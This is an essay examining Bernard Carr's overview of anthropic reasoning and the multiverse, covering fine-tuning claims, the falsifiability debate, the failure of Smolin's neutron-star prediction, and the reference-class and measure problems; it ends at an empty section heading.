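# Bernard Carr's survey of objections to anthropic reasoning and the multiverse

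## What does Carr's introduction cover, and what is an anthropic argument?

*Universe or Multiverse?* is a collection of 28 chapters by physicists and philosophers that Cambridge University Press published in 2007. Its editor, Bernard Carr, is a cosmologist at Queen Mary, University of London. The contributors argue about whether our universe is the only one or part of a multiverse, a set of universes that all really exist and usually have different physical constants. These constants are numbers, such as the strengths of the forces, that physicists have to measure because current theory does not predict them. The contributors also argue about anthropic reasoning, which explains a feature of the universe by pointing out that nobody could observe a universe without it. Carr's opening chapter, "Introduction and overview", explains how physicists came to take these ideas seriously and why many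 of their colleagues still object.

In 1979, Carr and the Cambridge astrophysicist Martin Rees published *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world*, a review in *Nature* of the physical conditions that life seemed to need. It showed that a few constants, together with gravity, fix the rough sizes of planets, stars and galaxies, so many surprising relations between those sizes follow from simple physics. Other features had no such explanation and seemed to depend delicately on coincidences among the constants. Physicists call this fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life or complex structure would be impossible if certain constants were slightly different. In *Introduction and overview*, Carr (2007) recalls that many physicists at the time disdained such arguments and thought they went beyond legitimate science. He adds that it probably did not help that some religious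 readers took the coincidences as evidence for a Creator.

### The book and its introduction

Carr's preface describes the three meetings that led to *Universe or Multiverse?*, all partly funded by the John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy with a long interest in science and religion. In 2000 the foundation gave a grant to Carr, Rees and two other cosmologists, who decided to spend it on workshops. Rees hosted the first, on anthropic arguments in physics, at his Cambridge home in August 2001. The foundation itself sponsored a conference at Stanford in March 2003, which supplied the book's title and about half its contents. Another Cambridge meeting, in September 2005, dealt mostly with particle physics. It was almost too late for the book, but Carr managed to add write-ups by Steven Weinberg, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking.

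The mood shifted a good deal over those four years. In his lecture slides *The Anthropic Principle*, Carr (2022) quotes Wilczek's recollection that the 2001 gathering had "a defensive air" and was full of people from the fringes of physics. By 2005, Wilczek wrote, the vanguard had "marched off to join the prophets in the wilderness".

Carr divided the chapters into four parts: overviews (Part I), cosmology and astrophysics (Part II), particle physics and quantum theory (Part III) and general philosophical issues (Part IV). He warns in the preface that supporters of the multiverse probably outnumber sceptics among the contributors and are more heavily represented in Parts II and III, while many of the contributors to Part IV are sceptical. *Exploring the multiverse*, a 2007 review in Physics World, singled out a chapter from Part IV in which the physicist Lee Smolin attacks anthropic reasoning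 as untestable and proposes alternatives.

The introduction begins with the sources of the multiverse idea (pp. 3–7). It then describes how astronomers' picture of the universe widened from the Earth to the solar system, the Galaxy and beyond (pp. 7–13). A short section headed "But is the multiverse science?" follows (pp. 14–17), and the rest summarizes the other chapters (pp. 17–27).

Carr argues about testability and theism in the few pages of his introduction on whether the multiverse is science. He does not give a numbered list of objections with a reply to each. He never names the problem of the reference class, the set of observers among whom we treat ourselves as a random member. It comes up only in his summaries of the chapters by Smolin, Anthony Aguirre, Don Page and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

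### The weak and strong anthropic principles

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the anthropic principle to a wide audience in a 1973 lecture, which he published as *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology*. The name comes from the Greek for "man". Carter and Carr both came to think it was a poor choice, because the arguments concern observers or complex structures in general.

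According to Carr's weak anthropic principle, which takes the laws and constants as given, our existence limits where and when we can observe the universe. This is a selection effect, a bias in what we observe that comes from the conditions needed for observing at all. *The anthropic principle revisited* (2007), his second chapter in the book, opens with the example of why the universe is as big as it is. The observable universe is roughly as large as the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang, about 10¹⁰ light-years, because the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. One could stop there and say that it just happens to be that old.

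In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke argued that observers should expect to find a universe about as old, and so about as large, as ours. Life needs heavy elements, which stars have to make, so there can be no observers until some stars have lived and died. After much more than 10¹⁰ years, the stars have burned out. A serious rival to this argument came from Paul Dirac, who, as Ellis (2011) recounts in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, had noticed numerical coincidences that relate the age of the universe to the constants. Dirac proposed that the strength of gravity changes with time, since otherwise the coincidences would hold at only one epoch. Dicke replied that they do hold at only one epoch, the one in which observers can exist.

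Carr uses "the strong anthropic principle" to mean that the existence of observers constrains the physical constants themselves. Other writers have used the term differently, some to mean that the universe has a purpose, and Ellis traces several versions. Carter wrote in 1974 that the universe "must be such as to admit the creation of observers". He meant this as a rule for predicting what the constants must be like, given that observers exist, though the wording can sound like a claim about destiny. In 1986, John Barrow and Frank Tipler added a "final" principle, absent from Carr's definition, that intelligence must arise and will never die out.

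The strong principle explains very little on its own, though. We can infer from our existence that the constants permit us to exist, but we still don't know why they do.

Carr's key step is to suppose that many universes exist, with constants that differ from one to the next. Most might have no stars or no chemistry, and no observers, but some permit life. Any observer must live in one of those, just as any observer within a single universe must live at a time when there are heavy elements and stars still burning. The constants become local conditions, like the temperature of a planet, and the strong principle becomes a case of the weak one applied across many universes. In *Life, the cosmos and everything*, his Physics World report on the 2001 meeting, Carr wrote that with multiple universes the strong principle "just becomes an aspect of the weak version". Carter had already allowed in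 1974 that a "world ensemble" could turn a prediction from the strong principle into an explanation, but only, as Ellis quotes him, "as a last resort".

This argument works only if the other universes actually exist, since otherwise there is nothing to select from, and if their constants vary widely enough to include the values that permit life. Even then, we should expect only that each constant lies somewhere within the range that observers need. A more precise prediction requires knowing how common each value is across the multiverse and whom to count as an observer.

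### Where the other universes would come from

Physicists have reached the multiverse by several routes, most of them while working on some other problem.

- In cyclic models the universe expands, collapses and bounces, so that universes follow one another in time.
- Inflation is a burst of accelerating expansion in the first moments of a universe. In *eternal* inflation it ends only in patches, each of which becomes a universe, while the space between them goes on inflating and producing more.
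- On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality.
- String theory, a candidate for a single theory of all the forces, appears to allow a huge "landscape" of possible vacuum states (10⁵⁰⁰ is the usual figure), each with its own constants.
- In brane models our universe is a sheet, or "brane", in a space with extra dimensions. Other branes may exist alongside it, and a collision between two of them could set off a Big Bang.

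The cosmologist Max Tegmark, another contributor, sorts the possibilities into four levels. Level I consists of regions from our own Big Bang that are too far away for us to see. Level II contains other Big Bangs or inflationary bubbles, where the constants may differ. Level III is the branching world of quantum theory, and Level IV contains universes with different mathematical laws. Philosophers divide the field differently. For example, Butterfield (2025), in *The Multiverse*, discusses quantum branches and inflationary bubbles alongside the much older idea of all logically possible worlds.

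Level I cannot explain fine-tuning, because the constants are the same throughout. Most anthropic arguments need Level II, where they vary. Ellis stresses that eternal inflation does not by itself make physics differ from one bubble to another. The string landscape could provide that variation while inflation produces the bubbles, but combining the two requires extra assumptions. Physicists had a strong motive for making them, because the combination offers an explanation of why the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, is so small.

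### Three fine-tunings, and what became of them

These arguments are worth little if the tunings are not real. Carr's second chapter lists a number of tunings, and three that he discusses have since held up to quite different degrees. In *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, a long review, the astrophysicist Fred Adams (2019) points out that fully assessing any tuning requires the probability distribution of each constant across universes, which nobody has. Without it, we can't assume that a narrow range is improbable.

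Stars make carbon out of helium late in their lives. Two helium nuclei fuse into beryllium-8, and a third must strike the beryllium almost at once, before it decays. In the early 1950s Fred Hoyle realised that stars could produce the carbon we see only if the carbon nucleus had an excited state, or resonance, at about 7.7 million electronvolts, which makes the last step far more likely. Experimenters led by Willie Fowler soon confirmed that the resonance exists.

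It seems generous to call this a successful anthropic prediction, as people often do. According to Ellis, Hoyle did not connect the resonance with life at the time, and the astronomer Virginia Trimble told the 2001 meeting that evidence for the resonance may already have been in the data. Hoyle's inference needed the premise that carbon is abundant, but not the fact that living things contain it.

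Heinz Oberhummer calculated how the carbon and oxygen output of red giant stars changes with the strength of the nuclear force. He reported at the same meeting that the force must be within about 0.5% of its actual value for stars to make enough of both. Carr's 2022 slides give 0.1%. But beryllium-8 is unstable by only about a tenth of a million electronvolts. If slightly different constants made it stable, stars could accumulate it and turn it into carbon later, without Hoyle's resonance. Adams and Evan Grohs explored this possibility in *Stellar Helium Burning in Other Universes* (2016). It wouldn't work in every universe, since a weaker nuclear force would make beryllium-8 even less stable than it is here. Still, Oberhummer's 0.5% applies to only one route to carbon, and a universe may have others.

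Carr argues that a nuclear force 2% stronger would bind pairs of protons into "diprotons". All the protons would then pair up soon after the Big Bang, leaving no hydrogen to fuel long-lived stars. In our universe, two protons do not stick together. For hydrogen to burn in the Sun, one proton must turn into a neutron just as two protons meet, which requires the weak nuclear force and happens very rarely. *Binding the Diproton in Stars* (Barnes, 2015) quotes Freeman Dyson's original observation that this reaction runs about 10¹⁸ times more slowly than one driven by the strong force, and that this is why the Sun lives so long.

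This argument has not held up. Luke Barnes, an astrophysicist, found that stars burning through the strong force would adjust their central densities and temperatures and have fairly ordinary brightnesses and lifetimes, provided gravity is weak enough. Adams, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Bound Diprotons and Enhanced Nuclear Reaction Rates on Stellar Evolution*, examined both parts of the supposed disaster. They note that most earlier authors had repeated the claim without detailed calculations, and they estimate that the strong force would have to be around 10% stronger to bind the diproton.

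They point out that neutrons were also present in the Big Bang. Protons already combine with neutrons through the strong force, with no electrical repulsion to overcome, so a bound diproton adds little and most of the hydrogen survives. They also simulated stars using a standard code, with reaction rates up to 10¹⁸ times normal. The stars did not explode, and their cores settled at about a million degrees, compared with the Sun's 15 million. These stars looked rather like red giants and were somewhat brighter and shorter-lived than ordinary stars of the same mass, though the smallest still lasted for trillions of years. Even objects of one to ten times Jupiter's mass could shine as stars.

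The Big Bang half is weaker because it relies on equilibrium estimates and assumed binding energies, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, but it agrees with most of the earlier calculations they cite. Carr's 2022 slides nevertheless repeat the 2% argument unchanged. The John Templeton Foundation's 2022 review, *Fine Tuning*, places both bound protons and the carbon resonance in a chapter on whether fine-tuning is an illusion.

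Cosmologists use Ω for the average density of the universe divided by the critical density, which is the density at which space is flat. According to Carr, Ω must lie between about 0.1 and 10 for life to arise. If it were much lower, matter would thin out before galaxies could form, and if it were much higher, the universe would collapse before life had time to develop.

Any departure from Ω = 1 grows as the universe expands, so even a range of a factor of a hundred today requires Ω to have been very close to 1 early on. By Adams's figures, for Ω to be close to 1 today, the departure must have been about 10⁻¹⁶ one second after the Big Bang, and about 10⁻⁶⁰ at the earliest time to which known physics applies. In 1979 this looked like extraordinary tuning, and life was one of the few available explanations.

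Two years later Alan Guth proposed inflation, which solves the problem without appealing to the existence of life. While space inflates, the departure from Ω = 1 shrinks by the square of the expansion factor. Reducing it from about 1 to 10⁻⁶⁰ therefore requires space to expand by a factor of 10³⁰. If N is the number of times space grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the condition is e²ᴺ ≥ 10⁶⁰, or N of at least about 70. Most models of inflation give a much larger N, so they predict a density very close to critical.

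Physicists have not settled whether this removes the tuning or moves it elsewhere. Adams reports an intense debate over how likely a universe is to start inflating, with some physicists calling successful inflation "exponentially unlikely" from reasonable starting conditions. Inflation must also leave density ripples of the right size to grow into galaxies. In the simple model Adams works through, this requires a constant no larger than about 10⁻¹⁴, though theorists would have expected a value close to 1.

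## Is the multiverse science if other universes cannot be observed?

Nobody has observed another universe, and on most versions of the multiverse nobody ever could. Carr accepts in his introduction that the idea is untestable at present and may remain so. Some critics conclude that it is not science, including the Nobel Prize-winning particle physicist Sheldon Glashow, the science writer Martin Gardner and the cosmologist George Ellis. Gardner complained that there is "not the slightest shred of reliable evidence" for any universe but ours.

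Carr answers with examples from history. In 1842 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever be able to study the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later did so by spectroscopy. Each element absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so the dark lines in a star's spectrum show which elements it contains. Cosmology itself was slow to be accepted as a science. General relativity gave it a mathematical basis in 1915, but many astronomers still doubted that anything existed beyond our own galaxy until 1924, when Edwin Hubble measured the distance to the Andromeda nebula.

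These cases show that people have sometimes drawn the limits of science too tightly. They don't show that today's sceptics are making the same mistake, and nobody keeps a list of the questions that scientists called unanswerable and never answered. Comte's example also differs from the multiverse because starlight was already reaching him, and he lacked only the means to analyse it. Light from beyond our cosmic horizon has not had time to reach us, so a better telescope won't help, and most of that light will never arrive if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Carr wrote in 2008 that the evidence for other universes could never be as decisive as the evidence for other galaxies. His historical examples are a good reason not to close the question for ever, but they give no reason to expect a positive answer.

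### Smolin's argument from falsifiability

In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, his chapter of Carr's book, Smolin follows the philosopher Karl Popper in requiring scientific theories to be falsifiable, meaning that an observation people can actually make could contradict them. His reason is partly practical. Although a successful prediction never proves a theory true, a failed one can show it to be false, which gives experts who disagree a way to settle the matter. Without this requirement, he fears, they could split permanently into rival camps, and he thinks this may already have happened over string theory.

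He takes the anthropic principle, as physicists use it in discussions of inflation and string theory, to rest on two premises:

- A: A vast number of universes exist, causally separate or almost so, and the physical constants differ among them.
- B: The constants are random across this ensemble, and the values found in our universe are rare.

If A and B are both true, our universe is a member of the ensemble, so any property astronomers discover in it belongs to at least one member. No discovery could therefore contradict A and B together. Smolin thinks a statistical test would fail too, because anyone who accepts B already believes that our universe is improbable. Finding that it is odd in another way would not count against B.

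This seems right as an argument against A and B in this bare form. But a theory detailed enough to produce an ensemble will usually imply more than A and B. For example, it may imply that a constant never takes certain values in any universe, and if we observed one of those values, the theory would be false. The statistical half of the argument is weaker still. A property that is rare among all universes can be common among those with observers, and what we should expect to see depends on the latter.

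Smolin accepts that some multiverse theories can be scientific. He proposes replacing B with B′, which specifies a mechanism that produces the universes and gives almost all of them some property W. Known laws and observations must leave open whether our universe has W, and a feasible experiment must be able to show that it doesn't. If the experiment shows that our universe lacks W, the mechanism is wrong.

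In a footnote, Smolin weakens the condition. Because of selection effects, he requires only that almost every universe *containing life* has W. This is a significant concession, because such a test works only if we assume that our universe is typical of those with life. Smolin makes this assumption explicitly later in the chapter. His opponents assume something very similar when they ask what a typical observer should see, though he rejects their version as too ambiguous to use.

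He still differs from them by requiring that W be unrelated to the conditions for life. To check this, he compares the universes the mechanism produces with a random sample of all the universes physics allows. Among universes with life, W should be common in those the mechanism produces and rare in the random sample. Otherwise, we would learn nothing about the mechanism from finding W.

Smolin argues that eternal inflation cannot meet this demand for ordinary particle physics. It creates universes at energies of at least about 10¹⁵ billion electronvolts, where the small masses of electrons and quarks have almost no effect. Those masses should therefore vary as randomly among its universes as in the random sample. He accepts that eternal inflation might make predictions about physics at much higher energies.

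### Cosmological natural selection and the heaviest pulsars

Smolin offers cosmological natural selection as an example of a falsifiable multiverse. According to general relativity, matter that collapses into a black hole reaches infinite density. Smolin supposes that quantum effects prevent this, so that the matter bounces and expands into a new universe that cannot be observed from the old one. He also supposes that the constants of each new universe differ slightly and randomly from those of its parent. Universes that make many black holes then have many descendants, most of which resemble them. After enough generations, most universes have constants near a local peak in black-hole production. If ours is typical, changing any constant a little should either reduce the number of black holes or leave it roughly unchanged.

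Smolin estimates that our universe contains about 10¹⁸ black holes left by exploding stars. Stars heavy enough to leave black holes form in very cold clouds of gas. Carbon monoxide provides much of the cooling, and dust made of carbon and ice shields the clouds from starlight. Smolin's theory therefore explains, without reference to life, why the constants permit carbon and long-lived stars. But he does not count this as a prediction, because observers like us need carbon and would find it under any theory. For a prediction, he needed a constant that affects black holes but not life, and he chose the mass of the strange quark.

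When a massive star explodes, its core may survive as a neutron star, but a core above a certain mass collapses into a black hole. A lower limit therefore means more black holes. The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown calculated that, if the strange quark is light enough, particles called kaons gather inside neutron stars and lower the limit to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. Without kaons, the limit would almost certainly be above 2 solar masses. The strange quark's mass has little effect on chemistry or star formation, so selection among universes should have made the quark light enough for kaons to gather. A sufficiently heavy neutron star would show that selection had not done this.

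Smolin gave more than one figure for how heavy a neutron star would have to be to refute his theory. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), he wrote that a pulsar (a spinning neutron star that emits regular pulses) above 2.5 solar masses would do so. His chapter repeats that 2.5 would certainly be enough, but its conclusions give the predicted limit as below 1.6. In *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006), he again used a limit of about 1.6 and mentioned one "dangerous case", a star that might exceed it but whose mass had not been measured precisely. In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), Brown, Lee and Rho accepted that a neutron star of about 2 solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on the theory or falsify it.

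Astronomers have since found such stars. *Leveraging differentiable programming in the inverse problem of neutron stars* (2025) lists three pulsars with radio-timing masses of 1.937 ± 0.014, 2.01 ± 0.04 and 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses. The lightest is more than twenty standard errors above 1.6. Smolin replied to an early measurement of this kind in *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012). He now put the limit for kaon stars below 2 solar masses, so he denied that a star of 1.97 solar masses falsified his theory, though he still called it highly vulnerable.

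The heaviest well-measured pulsar is harder for him to accommodate. In *PSR J0952-0607*, Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025) put its mass at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses and inferred that the maximum mass of a neutron star is above 2.12 solar masses at three-sigma confidence. They rely on the light and motion of the pulsar's companion star, and they acknowledge that some uncertainties remain. *Descalarization bursts from Galactic supramassive neutron stars* (2026), a study of an alternative theory of gravity, still used this pulsar as the extreme case among known pulsars.

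No pulsar in these measurements has reached 2.5 solar masses, Smolin's most cautious threshold. But he chose that figure to allow for errors in Bethe and Brown's calculations. He predicted a limit of 1.6, and the higher one he adopted in 2012 now looks too low as well, so the prediction seems to have failed.

Smolin could try to rescue the theory by supposing that the strange quark's mass cannot change without changing other constants too, but in his chapter he rejected this move as ad hoc unless a well-tested fundamental theory required it. Others have kept the general idea and looked for different tests. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, a 2024 paper that acknowledges Smolin's comments, develops a version in which dark matter sets off the collapse of stars. It also reviews his original predictions, which it treats as "not necessarily ideal tests".

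The failure of Smolin's prediction helps his wider case, and Carr's. Smolin used a theory of unobservable universes to make a risky prediction about our own, and astronomers were able to check it.

### Which multiverse?

Another worry, raised by Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, is that "the multiverse" is not a single hypothesis. To specify a multiverse, a physicist must first describe the space M of all possible universes, and then give a distribution function f(m) for the number of times each possible universe m actually occurs.

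We can observe neither M, the set of possible universes, nor f(m), which describes how many of each kind exist. We don't know which other laws are possible, so we can't say what M includes. Assuming that everything possible exists doesn't determine f(m) either, because it only requires f(m) never to be zero, and infinitely many functions satisfy this. Universes like ours might be common under one such function and extremely rare under another. Stoeger and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown a multiverse exists if they cannot show which one. They even suggest that, on purely evidential grounds, 10¹²⁰ identical copies of our universe would be preferable to a varied ensemble, because a universe picked at random would then be certain to look like ours.

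A physical theory should supply f(m), as cosmological natural selection tries to do. Stoeger and his co-authors agree that a multiverse needs a definite generating process, but they object that the proposed processes depend on untested physics.

Martin Rees makes a "slippery slope" argument for including other universes in science. Some galaxies are too faint for present telescopes, but nobody doubts that they are a subject for science. Others lie beyond our horizon, and their light would reach us eventually if the expansion of the universe were slowing down. But the expansion is accelerating, so we will never see some galaxies from our own Big Bang. Rees sees no good reason to accept those galaxies as a subject for science but exclude galaxies from other Big Bangs.

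This argument is persuasive for galaxies just past the horizon, since it would be strange if the universe ended exactly where our view does. The last step, to truly separate universes, is much bigger. Stoeger and colleagues object that the causal connection with us weakens along the slope and disappears at this step, so the slope becomes "a vertical precipice". They also accuse Rees of shifting from what is observable in principle to what is real. Something can be real without our having any evidence for it. Rees has shown that a thing isn't unscientific just because we can't see it, but he still needs a reason to believe that the other Big Bangs happened.

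If a well-tested theory required a multiverse, we would have indirect support for the multiverse. Physicists already accept what general relativity implies about the inside of a black hole, which no outside observer can see, because the theory has succeeded elsewhere. Stoeger, in *Retroduction, Multiverse Hypotheses and Their Testability*, develops this argument using the philosopher Ernan McMullin's account of how scientists come to accept hidden entities. On this account, a theory earns support over time by fitting the data, leading to fruitful research, unifying separate subjects and agreeing with other established theories.

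Stoeger, a Jesuit at the Vatican Observatory, thought multiverse theories could be testable in principle, although his work with Ellis was sceptical. But he didn't think any had yet passed a test. Their supporters would first have to connect the speculative physics to physics we trust, and then find at least indirect evidence that the proposed process operated in the early universe. For now, he wrote, the multiverse was a promising speculation. The black-hole comparison can fairly be read the same way, because general relativity has passed many tests and string theory has not.

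Aguirre, in *On making predictions in a multiverse*, addresses the objection that we have only one universe to observe. He imagines a theory that gives one outcome of an experiment a probability of 0.99999999. If scientists ran the experiment once and got the other outcome, they would be reluctant to keep the theory and could reject it at a stated level of confidence, even if they could never repeat the test. Similarly, a multiverse theory would be hard to keep if it made the constants we measure extremely improbable for observers like us.

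Stoeger and colleagues reply that an improbable result is still possible, so no argument from probability can conclusively disprove a multiverse. This standard is too strict, because under it scientists could never reject a statistical theory, and cosmologists already test such theories against the one microwave sky they can see. Aguirre admits, however, that we have only a few dozen constants to measure, and that once we have measured them all we can run no more tests of this kind. Particle physicists, by contrast, can usually repeat an experiment until chance is no longer a believable explanation. Aguirre's method also needs a probability for each outcome, and no multiverse theory has yet supplied these convincingly.

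### Carr and Ellis in 2008

Carr and Ellis disagreed in print in 2008 about whether the multiverse counts as legitimate science, though they agreed that it has explanatory value.

Ellis was willing to extrapolate a little way past the horizon of what we can see, but he objected to claims about regions 10¹⁰⁰ times further away, where "you can say what you like and nobody can prove it right or wrong". Carr agreed that confidence must fall with distance. He also recognised that the main difficulty is in going beyond the unseen parts of our own universe to other universes with different constants.

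Ellis and Carr partly agreed about inflation. Ellis argued that known physics leads to a multiverse only through hypothetical physics, and that some versions of inflation produce just one universe. Carr thought the evidence for inflation was impressive, but he accepted that the case for the kind that creates many universes was "more equivocal". Both wanted astronomers to look for matching circles in the microwave background. Finding them would show that space is finite and so small that light has already travelled all the way round it, which would rule out the usual version of inflation with many universes. Failing to find them would not prove that other universes exist.

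Carr and Ellis disagreed more sharply about string theory. Ellis imagined someone who claims that leopards live in the mountains of Scotland but are too shy to be seen. Sheep vanish every year, and this person takes a study of fifty years of missing sheep as proof that the leopards exist. Ellis argued that a successful prediction is weak evidence when there are more ordinary explanations of the same fact. Carr replied that a theory can be scientific before anyone has tested all of it, and that it might take 200 years to solve the equations of string theory and test them. He argued that the difficulty of a question should not decide whether it is scientific.

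Ellis was most worried about the suggestion that scientific standards could change to accommodate the multiverse. If physicists relaxed the demand for tests, he warned, astrologers and supporters of intelligent design could claim the same exemption. He later repeated this complaint in Scientific American's *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, accusing proponents of "implicitly redefining" science. Carr answered that standards had changed before. A strict demand for experiments would have excluded astronomy, since nobody can experiment on a star. He agreed that a theory must be falsifiable to some degree, but asked "how much and how soon?"

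Carr doesn't really say how long a theory can remain untestable and still count as science. There is no obvious deadline, and atoms were once unobservable too. But if supporters of the multiverse can always ask for more time, no result will ever force them to give it up, and the disagreement will be permanent, as Smolin fears.

Carr did mention some tests that might come sooner. For example, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might find extra dimensions. Its experiments have searched for them and found none. This rules out some models with relatively large extra dimensions, but those of string theory could be far too small for any collider to detect. The result has therefore done very little to weaken the case for the multiverse, though a discovery would have encouraged its supporters. Smolin had already criticised "one way predictions" of this sort, which can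 raise confidence in a theory but never lower it.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute either. Butterfield wrote in 2025 that many philosophers and many physicists seriously advocate some kind of multiverse, though usually not the same kind. The 2026 edition has a section on how evidence could confirm a multiverse theory. In its last chapter, *Multiverses Compared—and Combined?*, he describes the arguments for the quantum and cosmological versions as powerful and partly empirical. He still calls both "very controversial" because there are rival explanations of the same phenomena, which is much the same reason Ellis doubted the leopards.

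## Whom do we count when we ask what a typical observer sees?

If a constant varies from one universe to another, a multiverse theory can predict only the probability that we will measure each value. Those probabilities depend on whether we count universes, volumes of space or observers. Aguirre lists seven ingredients that a sound prediction would need.

### Aguirre's seven ingredients

1. **An ensemble of universes**, each of which looks uniform to anyone inside it.
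2. **The parameters** that differ among them, such as the few dozen constants of particle physics and cosmology. Call their values α.
3. **A measure**, which is a choice of what to count when asking how common each α is. We could count universes, but if some are 10¹⁰ times larger than others, nothing stops us from dividing each large one into 10¹⁰ pieces and counting the pieces. We could count volume, but it grows as space expands. Baryons (mainly protons and neutrons) last a long time, but counting them leaves out any universe that has none.
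4. **A way to compute the probability** P_M(α) for the chosen object M, even if there are infinitely many of them. Imagine an infinite box of red and blue marbles. If we keep drawing one red and then one blue, half the marbles seem to be red. If we keep drawing one red and then two blue, a third do. We never run out of either colour, so we can get any fraction we like.
5. **A condition**, O, that picks out the cases relevant to us. It might be "contains an observer" or "matches everything we have measured so far".
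6. **The number of O-objects per M-object**, N(α), for example the number of observers per baryon.
7. **The assumption that we are typical** O-objects, which Alexander Vilenkin, another contributor, calls the principle of mediocrity.

Aguirre combines these in the formula P_O(α) = P_M(α) × N(α), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 90% of universes hold one civilisation each and the other 10% hold a hundred each. If we count universes, the probability of being in a crowded one is 0.10. If we count civilisations instead, we multiply each share by the number of civilisations per universe, which gives 0.9 for the sparse universes and 10 for the crowded ones. The probability of being in a crowded universe is then 10/10.9, or about 0.92.

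Aguirre calls the choice in step 3 the measure problem and the difficulty with infinities in step 4 the ordering problem. Most physicists use "measure problem" for both. If we can consistently calculate the number of observers per M-object, every choice of M should give the same final answer, though we would still have to choose O.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

Suppose 99 of the hundred civilisations in each crowded universe live under thick ice and never see the sky. If we want to know what astronomers should expect to measure, it seems reasonable to leave those 99 out. Every universe then has one civilisation that counts, and the probability of a crowded universe falls from 0.92 back to 0.10, although nothing about the universes has changed.

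If we widen the class and ask what a typical living being should observe, we also predict that we are probably insects or bacteria, as Aguirre and Tegmark point out in *Multiple universes, cosmic coincidences, and other dark matters*.

*Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory* (Weinstein 2005) gives a more elaborate case. Its "Googolverse" has 10¹⁰⁰ sorts of universe, of which 10⁵ contain observers. Nearly all the observers are Aliens, and only 17 sorts contain Humans. Our constants are typical of those 17 but not of the 10⁵. Weinstein, a philosopher of physics, expects most anthropic reasoners to conclude that the theory fails to explain our observations. A Human could reasonably reply that, because we are not Aliens, the theory explains them very well.

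Weinstein prefers the narrow class because scientists who correct for a selection effect normally use everything they know about how they got their data, and he sees no reason to do otherwise here. Aguirre objects that this can protect bad theories. He imagines a theory on which both the cosmological constant and the mass of the dark matter particle should almost certainly be much larger than what we measure. Someone testing it in 1997, before astronomers had measured the cosmological constant, would have rejected it after the measurement, but someone who invented the same theory later could take the small constant as given and never count it against the theory. Also, if we condition on everything we have observed, we can't explain any of it.

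In his chapter of Carr's book, the physicist James Hartle uses conditional probabilities in quantum cosmology. A theory of the laws and the initial state gives probabilities for entire histories of the universe, most of which may not include us. Hartle asks how probable an observation is given that we exist. Weinstein quotes Hartle's preference for "the weakest condition consistent with 'us' that plausibly provides useful results".

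This kind of conditioning doesn't have to involve counting. If the condition is only that at least one civilisation exists, the sparse and crowded universes in the example above both satisfy it, and the answer is again 0.10. To get 0.92, we have to make the extra assumption that we are one civilisation drawn at random from all of them.

Carr dislikes the name "anthropic" and in his second chapter proposes "Complexity Principle" instead, because the constants have to permit galaxies, stars, chemistry and so on, whether or not anything like us evolves. This is a sensible reading of the physics, since most of the calculations are about stars and nuclei, and nobody knows how to calculate where minds will arise.

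But I don't think Carr's proposal solves the counting problem. Step 6 needs a number, and complexity comes in degrees, so we still have to decide whether to count galaxies, planets with chemistry, or brains. A selection effect also requires an observer, and nobody sees a universe full of complex but lifeless chemistry, however well it satisfies a Complexity Principle. The proposal helps to say which universes are interesting, but leaves open how much weight each should get.

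### Bostrom's equation and Page's typicality

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, argues that cosmologists can't test their theories without some assumption that we are typical, because every possible observation occurs somewhere in a large enough universe. Black holes, for example, emit particles at random, so one of them will emit a brain with false memories of reading a thermometer if there are enough of them.

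If one theory puts the temperature of the microwave background at 2.7 kelvin, the measured value, and a rival puts it at 3.1, both still imply that some observer measures 2.7, so the fact that someone did can't favour either theory. The relevant evidence is that we measured 2.7. Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class. Very few observers would measure 2.7 if the 3.1 theory were true, so our measurement counts strongly against it.

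In his chapter of Carr's book, Bostrom expresses this idea as an "Observation Equation":

P(h|e) = (1/γ) Σ P(w) / n

Here P(h|e) is the probability of a hypothesis h given our evidence e. The sum runs over all possible observer-moments (brief stretches of an observer's life) that have evidence e and occur in a world where h is true. For each one, P(w) is the prior probability of its world, and n is the number of observer-moments in that world that share its reference class. Dividing by n shares the world's probability equally among them. The constant γ makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

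Suppose the 2.7 and 3.1 theories are equally likely beforehand and each describes a world with 100 observer-moments in the reference class. In the first world, 99 of them measure 2.7, and in the second only one does. The first theory contributes 99 × 0.5/100 = 0.495 to the sum, and the second contributes 0.005. Dividing 0.495 by the total, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.99 for the 2.7 theory.

The equation shows where the reference class enters, but not how to choose n. Bostrom set that problem aside in his 2002 paper and, for simplicity, used all observers who will ever have existed.

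In *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, his chapter of the book, the physicist Don Page (2006) treats typicality as a matter of degree. He defines it as the chance that a random observation would be at least as extreme as ours. In his example, a parameter can be −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. To measure how extreme each value is, Page adds up the probability of everything at or below it, then of everything at or above it, and keeps the smaller total. These smaller totals are 0.2 for −1, 0.55 for 0 and 0.45 for +1, so −1 is the most extreme value and has a typicality of 0.2. The typicality of +1 is 0.65, the combined probability of +1 and −1, because both are at least as extreme as +1. All three values are at least as extreme as 0, so its typicality is 1.

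Judging a theory by typicality avoids penalising it just because it allows many outcomes. When a parameter can vary continuously, any exact value has zero probability, but its typicality can be anything up to 1. Page multiplies each theory's prior probability by the typicality of what we observed and rescales the results, as in Bayes's theorem. He counts conscious perceptions, so he doesn't have to define a civilisation, but he admits that we can't yet determine from physics whether a powerful computer is conscious.

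### The cosmological constant

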